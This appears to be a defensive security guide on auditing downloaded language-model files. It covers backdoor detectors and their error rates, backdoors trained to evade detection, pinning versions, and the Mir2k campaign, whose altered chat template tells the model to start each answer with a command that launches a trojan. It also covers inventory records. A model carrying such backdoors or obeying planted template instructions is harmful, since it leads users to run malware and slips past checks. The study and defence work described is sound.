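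| Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor | The agent's commands | One malicious command in many conversations | All | 1.73% of harmless commands |

The scanner's figures come from Khilar. These rates don't show much about how a method would handle an unfamiliar attack, because the researchers mostly tested the kind of backdoor they had designed for. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples.

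Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two models still differ internally. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, even if they don't contain the trigger itself. The method worked on several kinds of hidden behaviour, including backdoors made by other teams, but it produces a ranked list of suspicious prompts that someone then has to interpret.

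ToxScreen is a broader test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of one billion to 70 billion weights each. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 settings. However, the team had put the real trigger on the list, which an auditor can't do when the trigger is an unknown phrase of several words. Three methods that searched for a trigger from scratch never found it.

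Reading the weights is also not clearly better than running the model. Bulut gave the same language model a different page, which listed how the suspect model's predictions differed from the base model's on six example tasks. With this page, the language model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors, compared with 40 when it had the page about the weights. For adapters, it caught 41 of 48 backdoors with the page about predictions and none with the page about the weights.

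Zeng and colleagues had two of the strongest available language models inspect whole model files, which they could also run. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the clean models but also cleared 47 of the edited ones. A clean verdict from either model is therefore of limited use.

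False alarms matter as much here as they do for pickle scanners. If one of 1,000 files had a backdoor of a kind that Zeng and colleagues' detector can recognise, the detector would probably flag that file, but at the rates in the table it would also flag about 97 harmless ones. The real false-alarm rate could be quite different, since the estimate is based on 31 clean models.

Attackers can adapt as well. Khilar trained backdoors specifically to evade the ranking, and the ranking failed every time, although the backdoors worked as well as before. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knows the method. Haselhorst and colleagues tested such an attacker, who could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but a cleverer one might.

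In certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the weights would detect, according to mathematical proofs that Khilar summarises. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. One theorist has argued that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples should be recoverable, because a rule that is easy to teach is also easy to find. Khilar's successes are consistent with this argument but don't prove it.

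Someone with a GGUF file on a laptop has further reasons for caution. Many of the results come from tiny models, and Khilar says that TrojAI, a US government research programme on such backdoors, concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that detectors were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Quantisation would also probably blur the small differences that Khilar's and Bulut's methods depend on.

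### What an ordinary user can do

A test that takes less work is to raise the temperature, a setting in the software that runs the model. Higher values make unlikely words more common. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoored agents sometimes produced the malicious command at high temperature without the trigger. At the highest setting they reported, this happened on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. A harmless model with similar training never produced the command in 12,000 attempts.

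At a rate of 2%, 200 prompts would have about a 98% chance of exposing the command at least once, a great improvement on 300,000. But the team tested only one command and knew exactly what to look for, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wants.

Monitoring an agent's commands doesn't require the user to know the trigger or where the bad behaviour comes from, so the same monitor might also catch a command that originated in an altered chat template. The monitor added about half a second per command on average. It caught every malicious command in the test, but this result deserves some scepticism because the command was the same each time. Monitoring commands also offers no protection when the harm is a false answer that the user believes.

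### Whether criminals use backdoored weights

PoisonGPT was a research demonstration of this kind of attack. According to Zeng and colleagues, the company Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J-6B in 2023 to state a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still did well on standard benchmarks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that such an attack has already happened in the wild and gives PoisonGPT as the example, but the demonstration shows only that an attacker could have done the same.

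There appears to be no public record of criminals using a backdoor in a language model's weights. The malicious repositories that researchers exposed in 2026 relied on scripts, Python files, chat templates or hidden bytes. Attackers may not have needed a harder method, since a script that steals passwords works as soon as somebody runs it.

Such attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. A stolen password may leave traces in a network log, but a model that occasionally writes insecure code looks like one that makes mistakes. The hub's scanners and Düzgün's survey probably would not have detected it. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against large, conspicuous campaigns, but weak evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen targets.

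The incentive to hide malicious behaviour in model weights is growing as more people give agents access to their files and command lines. Microsoft's security researchers now treat the risk as practical, and their *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

For most organisations, restricting what an agent can do is a better use of time than searching its weights for a backdoor that may not exist. Even an agent with a backdoor can't leak a password it can't read. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and important systems out of the agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it does anything consequential.

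## Update history: changes to a file after it was published

An audit of a model file doesn't cover versions the publisher uploads later. A new version may have the same repository, name and size, and a program that requests the model by name will download it without warning. Most such updates are made in good faith, and some fix real faults. But in November 2026, Mir2k, one of the two accounts behind the malicious GGUF models, first published its files and then activated the attack by updating them.

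### How one name comes to mean different bytes

On Hugging Face, a request for a model normally goes to a branch named `main`, which is a label for the newest commit. When the owner uploads a corrected file, the hub records a new commit and moves the label to it. The old version stays in the history, but only people who request its commit will get it.

A replacement file can have the same name and size as the original. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* includes the history of a `model.safetensors` file that was added in November 2022 and replaced in April 2024 to update some tensor names. Both versions are 440,449,768 bytes, so an inventory that recorded only names and sizes would have missed the change.

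A version tag such as `v1.0` looks more permanent than a branch name such as `main`, but the owner, or a thief with the owner's access, can attach the same tag to different files. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) describes tags as a way for users to return to a particular version, which works as long as nobody moves the tag. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security faults, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that flags code that downloads `v1.0.0` as well as code that downloads `main`.

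Ollama's tags are the labels after the colon in names such as `qwen3:8b`. Each tag points to a manifest, which lists the model's files, and the publisher can point an existing tag to a new manifest. Anyone who pulls the same name again then receives different files.

An owner can also erase a repository's history. Hugging Face's super-squash operation compresses it into a single commit and permanently removes the old versions of large files. In *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a thread on the company's forum, an apparent staff member explains that repositories are meant to keep their history and that squashing is for expert users. Storage costs money, so a converter with hundreds of quantised files has a legitimate reason to squash, but doing so would also remove the evidence of any earlier malicious version.

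Finally, someone can delete a repository and create another at the same address. Saraf and Balassiano showed that the new one can be created by a different person.

### What each identifier fixes in place

| Identifier | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, such as `main` | Nothing | Every file |
| Version tag on Hugging Face | Nothing, if the owner moves the tag | Every file |
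| Full commit hash | Every file in one recorded state of a repository | Whether the hub still has that state |
| SHA-256 hash of a file | The bytes of that file, wherever it is | The files beside it |
| Ollama tag | Nothing | The weights, template and settings |
| Digest of one part of an Ollama package | The bytes of that part | The other parts |
| Hash of a whole Ollama manifest | The complete list of parts | Whether the library still has them |

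In Ollama, a digest is the SHA-256 hash of one part of a package. Checking the digest of the weights isn't enough to detect every update, because a typical package keeps its template in a separate part, which the publisher could change without changing that digest.

A commit hash changes whenever the owner edits anything in the repository, even a spelling mistake in the model card, so a new commit doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed. To check whether it has, the auditor has to compare the model file's own hash before and after the commit.

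Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for large files. According to an older edition of its *Hub Python Library documentation*, it identifies small files by the SHA-1 hash that the version-control program Git uses. A template in a small file beside the weights may therefore appear not to match an identical copy. Computing SHA-256 for both copies avoids this.

None of these identifiers shows where a file came from. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares a four-bit model with its 16-bit version and gives the hashes of the four-bit files, but the researchers could not verify that both versions came from the same revision of the weights. They therefore could not attribute the differences between them to quantisation alone.

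### What pinning requires

To pin a model on Hugging Face, a program has to request a commit by its full hash. The shorter seven-character form does not work in a download request, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) has an otherwise exemplary table listing the repository, precision, commit and download date of each of the 15 GGUF files it used. The table gives the commits in the short form, so anyone repeating the work has to look up the full hashes first.

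Recording only what the program asked for is also not enough. A reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, another forum thread, distinguishes the requested revision, which may be a branch or tag, from the exact commit it led to. A log that contains only "main" doesn't identify any version. If a runtime accepts only names, the practical equivalent of pinning is to download the file once, check its hash and then always load it from disk.

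Few developers pin the models they use to a specific version. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models and found that 47 (12%) specified a model version. Some of those used version tags, which Bandit would not accept, so the share with a true pin is probably lower. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, found unpinned models in 72 of 200 systems (36%). This seems to conflict with the first result, but the 36% is best treated as a minimum, because many of the systems rent models over the internet and the team checked how often its detector raised false alarms, not how many unpinned models it missed.

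An unpinned model is most dangerous when the program also runs code from the repository. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where software loads a flagged model with `trust_remote_code` explicitly turned on. If such a program follows `main`, the repository's owner can change the code it runs without changing the weights.

### The Mir2k campaign

Düzgün called Mir2k's method "Plant First and Arm Later" and knew of no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program hidden after the weights with a template that changed days later.

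| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty |
| 22 and 24 November | It uploaded two working models with a Windows trojan after the weights and harmless chat templates |
| 26 November | It replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scanned the hub the same day |
| 27 November | Düzgün published the findings, by which time the two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads |
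| 28 November | Faisal reported that Hugging Face had disabled the repositories |

The empty repositories were named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k presumably wanted pages ready for when those models came out.

The new templates contained an instruction in French telling the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. According to ThreatRoundup, the first version looked for the file in a fixed location in the Downloads folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. The attacker had probably realised that many people keep their models elsewhere.

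KIberblick reports that if someone ran the command, the trojan could read passwords saved in three browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also targeted two brands of cryptocurrency wallet. It marked itself as a critical process, so trying to stop it crashed Windows. KIberblick advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer and change their passwords on a different computer.

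Copies of the models downloaded before 26 November contain a working trojan but not the instruction that would lead users to start it, so they are less dangerous than later copies. The published download counts don't separate earlier downloads from later ones. KIberblick recommends taking an early copy out of use and, in a company, asking the security team whether they need it as evidence before deleting it.

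Because the template is inside the GGUF file, each replacement changed the file's SHA-256 hash. Each model therefore existed in at least three versions, and a search for only the latest hash would miss the earlier ones. Hashing the tensors separately would link the versions, provided the attacker changed only the template.

A careful user who read one of the templates on 25 November and approved the model would have been right about the template, but a day later the same name led to a different file. The approval would have been incomplete even before the change, since comparing the file's length with its tensor table would have exposed the extra bytes.

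A verdict on a model file therefore applies to only one hash and reflects what was known on one date. The same name can later lead to a different file, and people can learn more about a file that hasn't changed. The file from 24 November is the same today, but on 25 November nobody had publicly reported what was in it. A virus scan would have been little help because, according to KIberblick, Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB, and most GGUF models are larger.

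### What honest updates look like

Most changes after publication are routine. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) lists new licences, base-model details and documentation links among the subjects of commits on the hub. The history of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Castaño and colleagues use as an example, includes edits to the model card, the tokenizer and a settings file.

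Converters may also replace a file to correct a chat template that stopped the model from using tools, or to quantise the weights again with an importance matrix. An auditor can't tell a corrected template from a malicious one without inspecting it, since either change produces a new GGUF file with the same weights and a different hash. A licence change may leave the GGUF file untouched, but somebody should read the new licence before adopting the new version.

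Publishers tend to make their changes in quick succession. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but a few very long gaps raised the mean to 52.6 days. This suggests that most owners upload their files, fix a few mistakes within the hour and rarely return. An update to a repository that has not changed for months is therefore unusual enough to be worth checking.

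A change to a published file may come without an explanation. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of version names, covers 52,227 language models. Only 3,471 of them (6.64%) had a version in their name. The team read a sample of 384 names individually and found 148 different naming patterns.

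Of about 1.28 million file changes in these repositories, 40.87% affected files that hold weights. The study concludes that version names reflect only 0.66% of the changes to such files. However, that figure appears to be the number of models with a version in their name divided by the number of changes to weights files:

3,471 ÷ (1,282,874 × 0.4087) ≈ 0.66%

The result shows that a name could rarely alert users to new weights, but not how often a commit message or model card explained the change. Many of the changes may also be successive uploads from a single training run, which few users would have downloaded.

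When publishers do use version numbers, the numbers give little indication of whether the weights, the settings or only the documentation changed. Ajibode and colleagues found that a major version, such as a move from v1 to v2, involved 31 changes on average, compared with 10 for a minor one, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Publishers also often put each version in a separate repository, so someone watching the old one for updates would not learn that a corrected model exists.

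### Following the newest version or pinning

A user who always downloads the newest version gets repairs immediately, but also gets any malicious changes. Anyone who had an early Mir2k file and downloaded it again on 26 November would have replaced an inactive trojan with one that the model's output prompted them to start. Pinning the model to one version prevents this, but it also blocks repairs. A user who had pinned one of the DeepSeek Coder conversions that lacked a chat template would keep getting poor answers even after the converter had added the template.

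Pinning a model file to one version is a better default than updating it. The flaws that let a file attack a computer are mostly in the runtime, which a user can update while keeping the same model. An update to the model itself usually improves its answers, which can wait until someone has reviewed it. Pinning is often a poor default for runtimes because, as with other software, attackers learn about an old version's flaws and look for machines that still have them.

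Some users may prefer to wait before adopting an update. Waiting a week would have kept them from receiving the altered Mir2k templates, because Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by then. But this works only if somebody else finds the problem within the week, and a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for much longer.

The main danger of pinning is that nobody reconsiders the pin. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their models in 14% of the steps from one release to the next (406 of 2,814), about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They tended to add models without removing the old ones, and sometimes added a model only to test another whose performance they were unsure of. The study counted models that projects added, removed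 or exchanged, so it would probably have missed new weights under an unchanged name.

### Reviewing an update

A pin needs a routine for moving it. The following procedure takes a few minutes when little has changed:

1. Look up the newest commit on the hub and compare it with the pinned one. If they match, stop.
2. Compare the SHA-256 hash that the hub lists for the file with the hash of the approved copy. If they match, only other files have changed, so read those changes, including any new licence.
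3. If the hashes differ, download the new file by its full commit hash into a separate folder, and leave the approved file in use.
4. Check the new file for bytes that no runtime reads. Then compare the two files' metadata, templates and tensor hashes.
5. Look for the publisher's explanation of each difference, and check whether it fits what actually changed.
6. Test the new file in the runtime that people will use.
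7. Move the pin to the new commit, and keep the old file in case the new one causes problems.

Between reviews, an auditor can quickly check a GGUF repository's current template on the hub without downloading a file. For example, the hub's record for ggml-org's *Qwen3.5 0.8B GGUF* includes the whole template, along with the model's architecture and number of weights. A change in the template is a good reason to begin a review, but this check can miss changes because the record, like the model pages that Fogel examined, has only one template for a repository that may hold several files.

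What the reviewer does next depends on which part of the file changed:

| Difference | Possible honest reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Names or licence in the metadata | A correction | Read the changed entries |
| Chat template | A bug fix or support for tools | Read every changed line and compare it with the developer's template |
| Some or all tensors | A new importance matrix, different precision or further training | Repeat the conversion if possible, and test the model again |
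| Number or shape of tensors | A different model under the old name | Treat it as a new model |
| Extra data after the weights | Hardly any | Reject the file |

Many honest changes come without an explanation, so the lack of one doesn't prove that an update is malicious. The reviewer can still decline the update without proof. If the approved file works and nobody can explain why the new weights differ, the reviewer loses little by keeping the old file.

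If an auditor had approved an early Mir2k file, the 26 November update would have been easy to reject. The tensors would have matched, but the new template would have contained an added instruction to begin every answer with a command, which no bug fix needs. An update that changed the weights would be much harder to judge.

### When the original repository has gone

A pinned download may eventually fail because the hub no longer has the commit. This is safer than receiving a different file, but a developer may be tempted to get the program working again by removing the pin, which means accepting whatever is now at that address.

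It is better to find out why the commit disappeared. If the owner squashed the history, the repository will still exist and may contain the same file under a new commit. The auditor can compare the file's SHA-256 hash with the recorded one and, if they match, pin the new commit. If the owner deleted a large file to save space without rewriting the history, the old commit may still be visible, but Hugging Face warns that checking it out will fail.

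If the hub has disabled a repository, nobody should use the local copy until the auditor knows why, since the reason may be a licence dispute or malware. The auditor should search security reports for the file's hash as well as its name. If a new repository appears at the old address, the auditor should treat it as the work of an unknown publisher until its files match the recorded hashes.

If the owner has merely left, the local copy is as good as before. An organisation that kept a checked copy in its own storage, as KIberblick recommends, can keep installing it. Without such a copy, it can look for a file with the same SHA-256 hash in another repository, or make a new conversion from the developer's original weights. The organisation should also save the licence and model card while they are still online, because they usually disappear with the repository.

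Once a publisher has gone, they will issue no more corrections, and the hub will show no new scan results for the file. If people use the model every day, this is a good reason to choose a maintained replacement before a fault makes the change urgent.

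## The inventory: what to record for each file on each machine

If an organisation doesn't know it has a model, it can't review the model's updates or notice that the model's repository has gone. An inventory lists the model files on every machine, with enough detail about each copy to show whether a new warning applies to it. The first job is to find the files, many of which are in folders their users have never opened.

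### Where programs keep model files

| Program | Usual folder | What the folder and file names reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face libraries | `.cache/huggingface/hub` in the user's home folder | Account, repository and commit |
| Ollama | `.ollama/models` in the user's home folder, or `/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models` for a Linux service | Registry, publisher, tag and the hash of each part |
| LM Studio | `.lmstudio/models` in the user's home folder | Publisher, model and file name |

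The Hugging Face cache preserves the most about a file's origin. Each repository has its own folder, named after the owner and the repository, so the files of `julien-c/EsperBERTo-small` are in `models--julien-c--EsperBERTo-small`. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, a subfolder called `blobs` holds the file contents, and another called `snapshots` arranges them by version. In the examples in Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*, the name of each snapshot is a full commit hash. An auditor can therefore often read the account, repository and exact commit from the disk, even if the user remembers nothing about the download.

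Ollama keeps each part of a package in its own file. The file's name is `sha256-` followed by its hash, according to Ludwig's (2026) tutorial for the hosting company centron. Several tags can share the same weights, so an auditor should count the weights files, not the tags.

Ollama's short names also omit part of the address. According to Mintlify's guide, a full name contains the host, namespace, model and tag, and Ollama fills in its own registry and the namespace `library` if the user leaves them out. The name `qwen3:8b` therefore stands for `registry.ollama.ai/library/qwen3:8b`. The inventory should contain the full name, since the host is the quickest way to spot a model from an unusual source.

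LM Studio keeps the original file name but not the commit. Users can also add files by hand and name the folders themselves, so a publisher's name in the path suggests the file's source but doesn't prove it.

Models may be stored outside these folders. A user can move the Hugging Face cache by changing the `HF_HOME` or `HF_HUB_CACHE` setting, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains, and can move Ollama's models by changing `OLLAMA_MODELS`. In ArchWiki's *Talk:Ollama* (2025), two users of the same Linux distribution disagree about where Ollama stores its models. One gives the standard folder, and the other points out that the distribution's own package uses `/var/lib/ollama`.

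A program running in a container uses different file paths from the host machine. ZimaSpace's *How to Check If a Local LLM Uses the Right Model Files* recommends finding the host folder that corresponds to the path the runtime uses. Some container images include the model itself. If such an image is stored as compressed archives, an ordinary search won't find the model until someone unpacks the image.

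One file on a shared drive may appear on twenty machines under twenty different paths. The file needs one record that lists every machine that loads it. Replacing the file changes the model for all of them at once.

### Searching by content as well as by name

A search for names ending in `.gguf` would miss files renamed without that extension and every model that Ollama has downloaded, since Ollama's file names end in a hash. Every GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, so a script can identify one under any name by reading the first four bytes of each large file.

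Checking the first bytes doesn't work as well for other formats. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, which varies. Newer PyTorch files are ZIP archives, so they begin with the same bytes as many office documents. For these formats the auditor needs the file extension, and can then inspect any other unexplained file over, say, 500 MB. The search should also cover settings files and Python files in model folders, because one of the malicious repositories of November 2026 had no weights.

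The results are worth comparing with each runtime's own list of models. A file that isn't on the list may be a forgotten copy, and an entry without a file may be a cloud model. Cloud models run on Ollama's servers and need a different kind of review.

Some neighbouring files are private. *How Ollama Stores and Runs Models Locally* (sudipidus, 2025) shows a folder tree with a private key and a history file, which can contain what users typed. The tree also includes logs, which may help to date a download. An auditor should collect only the model files' details and not copy the whole folder.

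### How long hashing takes

Computing a hash means reading the whole file, so the time depends mainly on the speed of the disk:

time = total size ÷ reading speed

A collection of 1 TB holds about 220 files of 4.5 GB. At typical speeds, hashing all of it would take:

- 33 minutes on a solid-state drive that reads 500 MB a second
- 1 hour 51 minutes on a hard disk that reads 150 MB a second
- 2 hours 32 minutes over an office network that carries 110 MB a second

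These estimates assume that the processor can compute SHA-256 as fast as the data arrives, which recent ones generally can. Hashing the tensors separately may mean reading the files a second time. Even so, hashing takes little time when each machine hashes its own files. A laptop with 50 GB of models and a solid-state drive would need less than two minutes. For a shared drive, running the script on the server that contains the disks is faster.

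With Ollama, an auditor can get a first list of hashes in seconds by reading the file names. But someone can change a file without changing its name, so the script still has to compute each file's actual hash at least once.

### Models that nobody manages

Nobody seems to have measured how many unrecorded model files are on office laptops. The closest evidence comes from Ollama servers that accept requests from the internet, because researchers can list their models without logging in.

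Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that Ollama's own example for the container program Docker makes the server reachable from other machines. This may be why published accounts of Ollama's default disagree. ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't block these connections because Docker routes traffic around it.

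Estimates of the number of open servers vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different hosts over 293 days. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found over 25,000 in a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 open servers. The table also includes Cyera's estimate.

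| Count | When | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 |

Much of the difference probably comes from method. The SentinelLABS total includes every host that appeared at any time, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, which is close to insecurestack's number. Scans can also miss servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study, found that over 25% of open Ollama servers were not on the program's usual port (the numbered channel where it accepts connections). An auditor who checks only that port on the office network could miss a similar share.

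The number of open servers appears to be growing. The search that found over 25,000 in April 2026 had found 1,139 in September 2025, although insecurestack thinks better indexing accounts for part of the increase. Censys reported a 63% rise over nine months in AI systems of all kinds on the open internet (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 open AI services, of which only 2% had a login check.

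Rapid7's results matter most for an inventory because they concern the models themselves. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), the model list contained signs that strangers had used the server. A single server could have several of these signs:

| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical internet address | 1,817 |
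| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` together, probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as password lists | 55 |

These entries show that somebody probably gave the server commands, but not that they stole anything. Rapid7 had no evidence that the attempts to reach password files had succeeded. Servers that anyone can reach are likely to be worse managed than the average office computer, so 54.8% is not an estimate for laptops. The finding does show that a machine can contain models that nobody responsible for it installed. An inventory based on asking staff what they downloaded would miss those models.

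This can happen even on a machine that isn't open to the internet. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how Nvidia's NemoClaw used Ollama on Windows. A malicious web page could have reached Ollama through the user's browser and planted lasting instructions in a model. The model would have changed without a new download, so a record made when it was first downloaded would no longer have described it accurately.

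### The record

The table lists what to record for each copy. A script can fill in most of the fields, and a person has to supply the rest.

| Field | Reason to record it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and path | Someone may have to find the copy quickly | Script |
| Owner | Someone has to answer questions about it | Person |
| SHA-256 of the whole file | Finds exact copies under any name | Script |
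| Tensor hash | Finds the same weights in a file with different metadata | Script |
| Chat template hash | Finds the same template in any file | Script |
| Source address and account | Show whose updates and warnings apply | Cache folders or the user |
| Commit | Identifies one version, which a name can't | Cache folders or the hub |
| Download date | Places the copy before or after a change on the hub | Script, approximately |
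| Signature | Shows whose identity somebody checked | Person |
| Format | Determines whether loading the file can run code | Script |
| Quantisation | A test of one version doesn't cover another | Script |
| Companion files and their hashes | Adapters, settings, templates and Python files can change what happens | Script |
| Base model | Connects the copy to warnings about the original | Metadata, then a check |
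| Converter | Identifies another party who could have changed the file | Metadata or the source address |
| Licence | Determines what the organisation may do with the model | Person |
| Earlier hashes | Link the copy to versions that the machine used before | Previous scans |
| Last upstream check | Shows how old the information about updates is | Script |
| Runtime and its version | Determine which loading flaws matter | Script |
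| Tools and permissions | Determine how much harm a bad answer could do | Person |
| Checks done, with dates | Stop people assuming that somebody did the others | Person |
| Decision, reviewer and next review | Show who allowed what, and until when | Person |

The sections on source, lineage, format, the chat template and update history explain how to do the checks. Everyone should use the same tool for the template hash, because an extra line break at the end of the extracted text would change the hash.

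The inventory works best as two lists linked by the full-file hash. The first has an entry for each distinct file and records what can be determined from its bytes, such as the format, the quantisation and the results of reading the template. The second has an entry for each copy, with its machine, path, owner, source, runtime and permissions. If thirty laptops have the same file, somebody reviews it once, and any change to the verdict applies to all thirty immediately.

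The decision belongs in the record for each copy, because the same file may be acceptable in a chat program but too risky for an agent that can run commands. This is likely to matter often, since about 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study reported tool support, though that figure doesn't show how many were connected to tools.

For some flaws, the runtime version alone is enough to tell whether a machine is at risk. NewMaxx reports in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026) that Ollama fixed its memory leak in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, about ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw.

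### What to do when the answer is unknown

The record should use separate values such as "not checked", "unknown" and "none", because an empty field can mean that nobody has looked, that somebody looked and found nothing, or that there is nothing to find. For example, most models on open hubs have no signature, and "none" is a complete answer in their signature field.

Government guidance for ordinary software makes a similar distinction for the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations ask whoever writes an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. They also recommend marking a component's provenance as unknown when there is no clear sign of who produced it.

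Labelling a file "unknown" achieves little unless it leads to action. A file with a minor gap can stay in use, for example when the auditor knows its source and commit but not which version of a program quantised it. An unknown source is more serious and should lead to one of three decisions.

**Isolating the file** is right if it has extra data after the weights, if its template contains an unexplained instruction, or if it appeared on a server that outsiders could reach. In the last case, Rapid7 recommends treating the whole server as compromised if nobody can explain the model. Cornelißen suggests disconnecting the server and saving the model list, the logs and if possible the disk before deleting anything. The organisation should then use a clean device to change any passwords and keys the server could read, and rebuild the server. Deleting the unexplained model isn't enough. A model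 list with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove the server is safe either, because an intruder can remove entries.

Most unexplained files can be replaced from a known source, because they are probably ordinary copies of popular models. Downloading 4.5 GB over a 100-megabit connection takes about six minutes, much less time than tracing the old copy. The old file's hashes should stay in the inventory in case they appear in a later report.

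Some files have no replacement, such as a model that a former employee fine-tuned for the company. The organisation can accept such a file until a set end date if a named person takes responsibility for it. In the meantime, the model shouldn't have access to tools or confidential files. If nobody is willing to be the owner, the organisation probably doesn't need the model.

### An example record

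The following record is invented, including the company, the people and the converter account, example-quants. It includes only the first four characters of each hash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine and path | Laptop 07, in LM Studio's folder for example-quants |
| Owner | Priya Shah, design team |
| Full-file hash | 4c2a… |
| Tensor hash | 91d0… |
| Chat template hash | e05b… |
| Source | Hugging Face, account example-quants, commit 7be1… |
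| Download date | 3 September 2026 |
| Signature | None published |
| Format and quantisation | GGUF, Q4_K_M |
| Companion files | None |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, confirmed by a comparison of weights |
| Converter | example-quants; version of llama.cpp unknown |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 licence, read by the legal team |
| Earlier hashes | None |
| Last upstream check | 5 October 2026, no change |
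| Runtime | LM Studio with llama.cpp build b9100 |
| Tools | None |
| Checks done | File length, metadata and template on 4 September; no test for hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Decision | Approved for chat by Tom Okafor; review by 1 December 2026 |

The entry for checks also lists a check that nobody did, because a colleague might otherwise take "approved" to mean that the model can safely run commands.

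### One incident on three machines

On 20 November, a security firm reports that a thief took over the example-quants account. On 12 October the thief replaced the Llama file with one whose chat template contains a hidden instruction. The report gives the new file's SHA-256 hash, which begins with b71e. The company wants to know which of its machines are affected and which one to deal with first.

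Its inventory has three relevant copies:

| | Laptop 07 | Workstation 12 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | Original name | `support-bot.gguf` | `model.gguf`, inside a container |
| Recorded source | example-quants, 3 September | Unknown | The company's own build |
| Full-file hash | 4c2a… | b71e… | 77f3… |
| Tensor hash | 91d0… | 91d0… | 91d0… |
| Template hash | e05b… | c9a4… | c9a4… |
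| Tools | None | Command line | None |

A search for the converter's name finds only Laptop 07, which has the version from before the theft. A search for the reported hash finds Workstation 12, where somebody had saved the file under a new name. The record for that copy gives the hash of the malicious template, c9a4, and a search for this hash finds Server 3. A developer had changed the model's name in that file's metadata before building the container, which changed the full-file hash.

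The company starts with Workstation 12 because the agent there can run commands. It disconnects the machine, saves the logs and looks for anything the agent did after the file arrived. When the company accepted this file of unknown origin, it named an owner, so it knows whom to ask, but it mistakenly left the command line available to the agent.

The company replaces the file on Server 3 and then checks the answers the model gave users. Laptop 07 can keep using its copy, but nobody should update it from that account.

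All three copies have the same tensor hash. If the security company later finds a problem in the weights of the September version, the company will already know that all three machines have those weights.

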